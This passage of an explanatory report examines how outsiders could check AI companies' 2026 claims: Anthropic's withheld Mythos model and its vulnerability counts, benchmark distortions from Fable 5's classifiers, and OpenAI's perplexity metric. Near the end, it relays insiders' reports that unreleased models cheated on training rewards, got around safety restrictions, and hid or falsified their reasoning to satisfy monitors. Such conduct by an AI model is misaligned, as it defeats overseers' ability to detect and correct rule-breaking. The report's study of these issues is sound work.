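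| Legal exposure | Lawyers' changes concentrate on products facing lawsuits or official inquiries | Lawyers change unfavourable papers where there is little legal risk |
| Cost | Favourable and unfavourable work goes unpublished at similar rates, and staff may post rough notes | Finished papers wait months for approval |
| Safety hoarding | Useful methods stay private even when they are cheap to share and hard to misuse | The company shares them with rivals' safety teams |

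Trade secrecy explains DeepMind's six-month delay reasonably well, because a technique loses commercial value as rivals catch up. It would not explain the alleged blocking of papers that showed Gemini doing badly. For Meta, the most plausible motive is limiting legal exposure. The senators say in their letter that the company used attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, to conceal research. This motive is hard to remove by demanding honesty, because a company can avoid creating evidence for its opponents by not studying harm at all.

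The best evidence would be internal records that an outsider could inspect, including drafts from before and after review, the date each study was finished, and the reason for each refusal to publish. The company should record each reason when it refuses, because a reason first given after a newspaper asks is less convincing. If a company says it withheld a method to prevent misuse, the records should also show whom it warned.

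## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because people could use it to break into computers. Selected companies would get the model first, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have models with similar abilities soon.

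Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. In October 2026 it moved the members into a wider programme, with three levels of access for security professionals.

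News of the model had leaked before the announcement. Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing Mythos and that the model posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Investors had acted on the claim before Anthropic published its evidence.

### Two long reports and a technical post

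Anthropic published a system card, a risk report and a technical post on the same day. The system card was about 245 pages long and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. But very little of it concerned the claim in the headlines. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist and one of Anthropic's harshest critics, points out in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the card's cybersecurity section was seven pages long and included neither a count of zero-days nor a false-positive rate. The word "thousands" appeared only once in the card, in a passage about transcripts.

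The risk report dealt with a different danger, that the model might act against its developers' wishes. Anthropic revised the report three days after publication. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), testers had attacked only one key component of the company's monitoring system. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting this publicly, but an outsider could not have discovered the error from the first version.

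Most of the security evidence was in the technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It described a handful of flaws that developers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It also compared how often Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so these attacks might not have worked against an ordinary user.

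Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. That was a good reason for secrecy, and it fits the usual practice of responsible disclosure to a program's maintainers. But it also meant that readers had to take nearly all of the "thousands" of flaws on trust. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and offered hash commitments as a partial remedy.

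### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment is a short code computed from a secret text and published in advance, which later proves that the text existed unchanged on that date. Anthropic's procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a document about a flaw and keeps it private.
2. It puts the document through a public formula, SHA-3, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
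3. It publishes the hash.
4. Once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, it publishes the document. Anyone can put the document through the formula and compare the result with the earlier hash.

The method depends on two facts about the formula. First, nobody knows a practical way to work out the text from the hash, so publishing the hash doesn't help attackers. They could still test guesses, so the document has to contain details that nobody would guess. Second, nobody knows a practical way to write two different texts with the same hash, which stops Anthropic from swapping in a better document later. For the version of SHA-3 in the April post, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹¹² attempts, a 34-digit number.

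A matching hash shows that the document existed when Anthropic published the hash, but not that the flaw is real, that it is severe or that Mythos found it. The hash would also match if the document described an imaginary flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty."

A dishonest company could also publish 100 hashes and open only the five that turned out well. The best protection against this is a complete public list from which the company never deletes anything, because outsiders can then count the hashes that stay unopened. Anthropic later set up such a list, which it calls a ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), hashes stay on the ledger permanently, and a withdrawn finding keeps its hash and date. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers never learn what it was.

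### What the opened commitments show

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash in their post with the document it was computed from, within 135 days of reporting the flaw the document describes. A copy of the post from 23 May, well within that deadline, still showed the hash for one document, about a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers' programs on shared computers.

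Readers can't tell from the ledger whether Anthropic kept the promise. The ledger uses a longer version of the formula, which gives a different hash even for an identical document, so they can't match its entries to the hashes in the April post. One opened entry, about a high-severity flaw in the virtual machine monitor Firecracker, fits the April description, but only the original document could confirm that they are the same.

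Outsiders can learn more from the ledger's commitments. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 of them on 2 November, and had opened those whose disclosure period had ended. The opened findings included about 95 published CVE records, the standard public identifiers for security flaws. Of these, 10 were rated critical, 42 high, 35 medium and 8 low. The flaws were in widely used software such as Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSSL and LibreOffice. Some of the findings came from other Claude models, and a few had two records.

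The opened commitments described real flaws, slightly over half of them serious, but outsiders know this mostly from the published advisories and the maintainers' repairs. The hashes show that Anthropic did not rewrite its findings afterwards. Each sealed document includes the severity rating from when Anthropic computed the hash, so a reader can tell whether anyone later made a flaw sound worse.

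Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records, and says that it can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic should instead rely on the earliest copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved.

### From 198 reviews to "thousands"

In April, Carlini and colleagues supported the figure of thousands of flaws with 198 of the model's reports, which security contractors hired by Anthropic had checked by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings were similar, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The announcement of Project Glasswing gave the figure of thousands without this condition.

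A sample of 198 can be large enough for such a claim. If someone picks the reports at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, even if the sample came from many thousands of reports. For a result of 89% the margin is about 4 points, so the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%.

But Anthropic sorted the model's findings and sent the contractors the most severe ones rather than a random sample. That was a sensible way to get dangerous flaws fixed, but it made the contractors' results a poor guide to the quality of the other reports. Suppose a model produces 5,000 reports and rates 1,000 of them as severe. If 95% of the severe reports are real but only 40% of the others are, reviewers who see only the severe ones will find that 95% are real, when the figure for all 5,000 is 51%. Reviewing more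 of the severe reports would not correct the error.

The 89% also measures agreement about severity, not the share of reports that describe real flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made this objection, saying that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and did not know how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. Anthropic had a partial answer, since most of the flaws in the post involved errors in how programs handle memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically by running the program. Carlini and colleagues said they had not yet found a false positive in one heavily tested program, the video software FFmpeg.

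Anthropic later published the missing figures. The May column below comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November column from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
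| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

(By November Anthropic was sending many reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, and the figures included other Claude models.)

Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, so Anthropic's models had found thousands of real ones even if every unreviewed candidate was a false alarm. That doesn't establish the April claim, which was about high-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview. The closest figures are from May, when the model had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Ottenheimer notes that people had checked 1,752 of these and found 90.6% real. That makes about 1,590 confirmed flaws that the model had rated as serious, six weeks after the announcement. The claim was probably right, but outsiders had no good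 way to know that in April.

The firms that checked the flaws worked for Anthropic, and their count of real flaws includes some that other people had already reported. Anthropic calls the number of repairs a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags behind. Only 75 of the serious flaws had been fixed by May, which Ottenheimer found damning. Anthropic replied that the disclosure period had barely begun, that some repairs appear without an announcement, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Ottenheimer accepted that these reasons explained the delay but asked why the reports did not include repairs, given that the model could find the flaws.

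In November, Anthropic also lowered its count of flaws reported to maintainers after finding that many were duplicates of one another.

### The UK institute's tests

The best independent evidence in April came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI used its own tasks to test the model, and it already had results from earlier models on those tasks. It did not check Anthropic's list of flaws.

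AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. On average, Mythos Preview got through 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

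With only ten attempts, a result of 3 successes is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally able and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence of a difference than the completed runs. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

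AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems once somebody had given it access to the network. It said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because its simulations had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

These results support part of Anthropic's warning. They come from AISI, which has no model to sell, and they measure marginal risk directly because AISI gave the same tasks to models that anyone could already use. They provide little evidence about whether Mythos could threaten a large bank or an electricity grid with a competent security team.

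### Small models find a showcased flaw

Within days, other companies asked whether public models could find the same flaws. AISLE, which uses AI to find and repair software flaws, gave the code behind some of Anthropic's public examples to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested found one of Anthropic's main examples, a serious 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written once their free use ran out.

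The older flaw in OpenBSD was much harder for the models. One produced the full chain of reasoning, another produced part of it, and one labeled the code sound. Fort, AISLE's founder, concluded that no single model is best at security work and that the system around a model, which is what AISLE sells, matters more than the model. He also said that Anthropic's results were real and that Mythos was almost certainly very capable.

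Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a similar test with two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. Both found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the cryptography library Botan in all three runs. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw or a flaw in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Vidoc also sells a competing product, but it published the models' failures as well as their successes, along with part of its prompts.

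Neither company could run Mythos Preview. They compared public models with Anthropic's account of what Mythos had done, so they could not measure how much better Mythos was under the same conditions.

### A supplied passage and a whole codebase

Fort gave the models the function containing the flaw, an explanation of what the function did, and sometimes a hint about what to look for. Someone searching for an unknown flaw has to work out which of many thousands of functions to examine. Commenters in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared that search to finding a needle in a haystack, and AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw.

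The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions, produces about 101 warnings, only one of which is correct. A second model that also always recognises the flaw, but wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions, produces about 6,700. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that used only the flawed function.

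Two days after publishing his results, Fort reported a follow-up test for false alarms. A reader had found that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's code after the developers had fixed it, so Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12. Only one model was right every time. The repaired code looks much like the flawed code, which makes this an unusually hard test, and the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions. Even so, the "eight out of eight" result was much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

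Fort had listed the main objection among his own caveats. He called the models' performance "an upper bound" on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He also argued that any well-designed system narrows the search before a model examines the code closely. Anthropic's system also did this, having Mythos rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigning separate copies of the model to different files.

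AISLE then tried to answer the objection by searching a whole codebase. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that sends every file to a cheap model, asks it for possible flaws, and has it review its own answers. He ran the program on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, and hundreds of possible flaws remained after this review. He examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones more closely with stronger AI tools, and several turned out to be real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and Fort sent the security team a report on another that had been in the code for about 26 years. Following Anthropic's example, he published a hash commitment to that report. The computing for all of these experiments cost less than $100.

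Fort also tested whether the scanner would detect the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found, but for this he ran it on the file that contained the flaw. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher ran the scanner on about 50 files.

| Test | What the models received | Result on the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, April test | The flawed function, with an explanation | All eight models found it |
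| Vidoc Security | The right file, which the model divided into parts | Both models found it in 3 of 3 runs |
| Fort, scanner | The right file, without hints | Six models found it in 1, 2 or 3 of 3 runs |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Two models seemed to miss it at first, before a rerun changed the picture |

AISLE's reply shows that cheap models can find new flaws in a large codebase, but not that they would have found this one. Fort did not report where the flaw would have ranked among the hundreds of candidates, and he looked closely at only the top few dozen. A person also had to decide which warnings to believe, and the $100 does not include that labour.

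### Finding flaws and building attacks

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview could both find flaws in programs and build the attacks needed to exploit them. The replications covered only the first claim. AISLE's models could discuss how someone might exploit a flaw, but both AISLE and Vidoc said they had not reproduced a working attack.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) stated that the ability to build complete attacks had concerned Anthropic most and was one of its main reasons for restricting the model. Ottenheimer, who had corresponded with Carlini about the distinction, complained in flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* that the argument had changed. The complaint is only partly fair. In its April post, Anthropic had already included the Firefox comparison and said that Opus 4.6 could find serious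 flaws almost everywhere the company had looked. It had never said that only Mythos could find them. But the announcement put the thousands of discoveries first, and it was natural for readers to take these as the reason for withholding the model.

The case for withholding Mythos depends on its marginal risk. Public models could already find many flaws, so Mythos probably added less at finding them than the headlines implied. The evidence that it added more at building attacks is stronger, but it comes mainly from Anthropic's own comparison and AISI's tests on undefended networks. Sceptics later pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI examined this argument in June. As with GPT-2, the lack of a visible disaster is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is much weaker evidence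 about careful attackers.

In July Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes new ways to attack two methods of protecting data. Anthropic's researchers found these attacks using Mythos Preview. Neither result threatened a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details at once, and cryptographers could check the mathematics without access to the model.

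### Was the warning marketing?

People give extra weight to an admission against interest, a statement that harms the person making it, because few people lie in ways that hurt themselves. A drug company that reports a dangerous side effect can expect to lose sales. But a company that says its model can break into every major operating system is also telling customers that the model is extremely good at writing and understanding code.

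Withholding Mythos cost Anthropic general sales of its best model for a time and gave rivals a chance to catch up. Anthropic also paid for the donations and for the computing behind the free credits. The credits cost it less than their face value of $100 million, because a company pays its own computing costs and not its list price. The delay may also have lost Anthropic few sales. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts* relays a Financial Times report that a shortage of computing power was holding up a wider release, and Anthropic could not have made sales it lacked the capacity to serve. That account is second-hand and deserves little weight without confirmation. Anthropic could still sell its other models in the meantime, and it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

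In return Anthropic got worldwide publicity and a close working relationship with many of the largest technology companies, which could start paying for the model when their credits ran out. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it was in ongoing discussions with US officials about the model, and argued that America and its allies had to keep their lead in AI. All of this would have been useful to Anthropic whether or not Mythos was as dangerous as the company said.

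Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is stronger evidence of danger if companies with safe models would rarely do the same. Suppose an outsider thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a company with a dangerous model would withhold it 80% of the time. If withholding is expensive, a company with a safe model might do it only 10% of the time, and the decision should raise the outsider's belief in the danger from 50% to about 89%. If publicity makes up for most of the cost, and a company with a safe model would withhold it 40% of the time, that belief should rise only to about 67%. The real percentages are unknown, but Anthropic's gains suggest that the second case is closer.

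Anthropic had defenders. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough". Schneier on Security complained about the evidence but said that Anthropic's approach resembled the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long asked for. The partners were also enthusiastic. Anthropic reported in May that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, and that Cloudflare considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. The partners had evidence that outsiders lacked, but they were also customers using free credits, and the public heard most of their findings through Anthropic.

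Sceptics answered that clever use of public models gave much the same results. Ben Harris, who runs the security firm watchTowr, told CNBC that people were getting "very, very similar results," Claw Times reports. *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), by Ottenheimer of flyingpenguin, advised company boards not to pay Anthropic extra for Mythos until its abilities had been independently verified. Harris and Ottenheimer were right that Anthropic wanted to be believed before outsiders could check most of its evidence. But a company can publicise a real danger for commercial reasons, and AISI's results and the hundreds of repaired flaws are evidence against any suggestion that this danger was invented.

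OpenAI's response is hard to interpret for the same reason. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies. OpenAI soon offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A competitor that thought the warning was unfounded could have sold its model widely and taken Anthropic's customers. OpenAI may have held back because it saw the same danger in its own tests, or because it saw how much attention a restricted release could attract.

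## Claims about models that outsiders cannot fully test, June to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after it withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and Fable 5 was the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic said these safeguards made the model safe for general use, and that without them people could misuse its abilities in fields such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Anyone could now pay to question the model, but the safeguards kept testers from measuring its abilities in the subjects where it might be most dangerous.

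### Which model answered

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Testers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

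Some testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a log but not in the answer. Anyone who collected only the answers would have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

The testing company Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 both with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% under the first method and 94th with 55.56% under the second.

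Neither figure is Fable 5's own accuracy, but together they put limits on it. Fable 5 correctly answered 55.56% of all the questions, so it cannot have refused more than the remaining 44.44%. Opus 4.8 correctly answered another 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62%, all of which Fable 5 had refused, so Fable 5 refused at least that many. If it refused exactly 37.62%, its accuracy on the questions it did answer was

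55.56 / (100 − 37.62) ≈ 0.89

or 89%. If it refused 44.44%, its accuracy was 100%. The true figure lies between the two, assuming that both published scores came from the same answers.

The range from 89% to 100% is therefore relevant to a reader who wants to know how much science the model knows, while 55.56% is relevant to a chemist who plans to use it without Opus 4.8. The choice made almost no difference on the Vals Index, which combines several tests (75.14% against 74.92%), so a reader who saw only the overall score would have missed the problem.

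Including or excluding the tasks that Fable 5 handed over also made little difference on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 23.8% and well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 15.8%. With the handed-over tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. This supports part of Anthropic's claim, because it shows that the safeguards responded to those subjects. But most of the questions were harmless, and ordinary exam questions do not show whether a determined attacker could disguise a harmful one.

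Outsiders also could not check how capable the model was behind the safeguards. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. Members of the public could not repeat the test on Mythos 5, because they had no access to it, or on Fable 5, because of the classifiers.

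Anthropic could also adjust the classifiers at any time. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals were still frequent with the next version in September. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, the score fell from 85.02% to 79.03% when tasks that needed another model's help counted as failures.

### Why ARC Prize declined

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private and requires every developer whose model it tests to agree to retain no data.

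Anthropic said it would use the stored data to deal with malicious activity, not to train models. Outsiders would have had to trust that statement, as they had to trust OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath, so the foundation had good reason to be strict.

Anthropic also had a safety reason for keeping the data. An attacker can spread an attack over many innocent-looking requests, and a company is more likely to notice the pattern if it can look back over several weeks. The rule was meant to make the model safer, but it also made the model's abilities harder to measure independently. Anthropic could exempt a few approved testers, but it would then be choosing who could test its model under those terms. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions. The Decoder later reported that Anthropic's newer Opus 5 had far surpassed Fable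 5 on ARC-AGI-3, one of ARC Prize's tests, so Fable 5 had evidently received a score by then.

### Answers that Anthropic secretly made worse

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that was much harder to detect. If someone asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing the training process for a new model, Anthropic made the answer less useful without telling the user. The system card mentioned three methods: changing the request before the model read it, altering the model's internal calculations while it worked, and retraining a small part of the model.

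Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a long document, but users could not tell when it affected them. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling the practice "shockingly hostile". The technology blogger Robert Scoble said he had never seen the AI community so angry about a major release.

Testers had a particular reason to object. They can count refusals and use the count to work out limits on a model's ability, as with GPQA Diamond, but they cannot do this with answers that the developer has quietly weakened. If Fable 5 solved 40 of 100 AI research problems, it might be able to solve only 40, or it might be able to solve 70 and have failed 30 because of the safeguard. Outsiders use such scores to judge how close AI systems are to speeding up their own development, so an artificially low score could falsely reassure them.

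Anthropic soon changed the safeguard so that requests about building advanced AI led to a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, with a notice in either case. It recorded the change in the system card's list of revisions. This fixed the problem for testers, but *Behold Mythos!* argued that Anthropic was still limiting help for developers who might compete with it. Anthropic could also sincerely want to slow the spread of powerful AI for safety reasons, and the restriction would look the same to users whichever motive it had.

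### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic then temporarily withdrew its latest Claude models, apologised to customers for the disruption and said it was working to restore access. While the models were unavailable, outsiders could not repeat published tests or check whether the revised safeguard worked as described.

The withdrawal also gave scientists reason to worry about relying on tools they do not control, as the loss of Codex had in 2023. Even while Fable 5 was running, its safeguards could refuse harmless questions in biology or chemistry.

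According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, addressed many users' complaints about Fable 5, including its frequent refusals of benign science questions. That made the service more useful, but scientists still depended on Anthropic to decide what its models would refuse and how long each would stay available.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

Outsiders could send questions to Fable 5 but not to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI kept for internal use. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies.

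The sources said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One of the two main problems came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. A more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions.

The second claim concerned the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which researchers monitor for signs of rule-breaking. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. If so, one of the main ways companies check their own models was becoming less reliable, and a company could sincerely but wrongly report that a model had followed the rules.

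Some employees thought the problems had technical solutions, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to reserve the most powerful models for internal use. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when that was expensive. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the models had become hard to control, but their general statements did not confirm it either.

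Accounts from two dozen sources are good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies, but weaker evidence about the models. The sources were not a random sample of employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. They may also have been describing the same few incidents. If 20 people heard about one alarming test from the same colleague, their accounts amount to one report of that test. Axios published no transcripts or test results that would let a reader tell whether a model deliberately deceived its monitors or just explained itself badly.

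Politicians reacted at once. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, in the International Business Times, reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to speak directly to the public, and that Senator Brian Schatz said delaying action until the following year was indefensible. Unlike the Axios report, testimony under oath would give outsiders names and details to question.

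### OpenAI publishes its training progress

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published two days before the Axios report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave internal scores for how well its models predict text. OpenAI had used the same kind of measurement to advertise GPT-2. He reported log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave each correct next token. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

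The table converts Pachocki's scores back into a typical probability (a geometric average), assuming that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
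| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, which he could not specify |

Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they could monitor models better. He expected that, as scores improved, models would more often recognise when someone was testing them and current auditing methods would work less well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

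He admitted several weaknesses in the measure. It does not capture the large gains models make by reasoning before they answer. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict. OpenAI's figures came from its own private code, while other companies use different test data.

Comparisons between companies are harder still because each may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. Their losses per token are then 0.90 and 1.00. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI's own chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

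The same post's stronger objection is that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was much more capable. A limit based on this score alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki had also matched scores to abilities in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which score.

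Microsoft then published a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. It used OpenAI's test data with permission and divided text in the same way. This shows that another company can use the measure, but Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI and described its access to the data as a special case. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's figures because they still had neither the data nor the unreleased models.

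An exact number is easier for outsiders to test than an unnamed source's remark that a model is "far more powerful". If OpenAI later released the data and a model, anyone could calculate the score and check whether the company's figure was right. At the end of 2026, some of the main statements about unreleased models were much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Statement | Who made it | What outsiders could check |
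|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models can prove important theorems | OpenAI and an Anthropic mathematician | The proofs, without access to the models |
| OpenAI's models have reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76 | OpenAI | The arithmetic, but not the measurement |
| Models hide their reasoning in internal tests | Unnamed sources | Whether public models do something similar |
| New safety requirements could slow releases | OpenAI | Release dates, but not the reasons for them |
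| Anthropic delayed training to improve security | Anthropic | Nothing without internal records |

(Outsiders could also examine damage that an unreleased model had done to somebody else's computers, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.)

### A proof that anyone can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those results by reading the arguments line by line.

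On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is 1/2. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines.

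Nobody could read 17 million lines, but nobody had to. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof after four checks:

1. The volunteers confirmed that Lean's version of the hypothesis was correct. The definition came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's files through Lean without errors and got the same exported proof.
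3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and not an easier one with the same name.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

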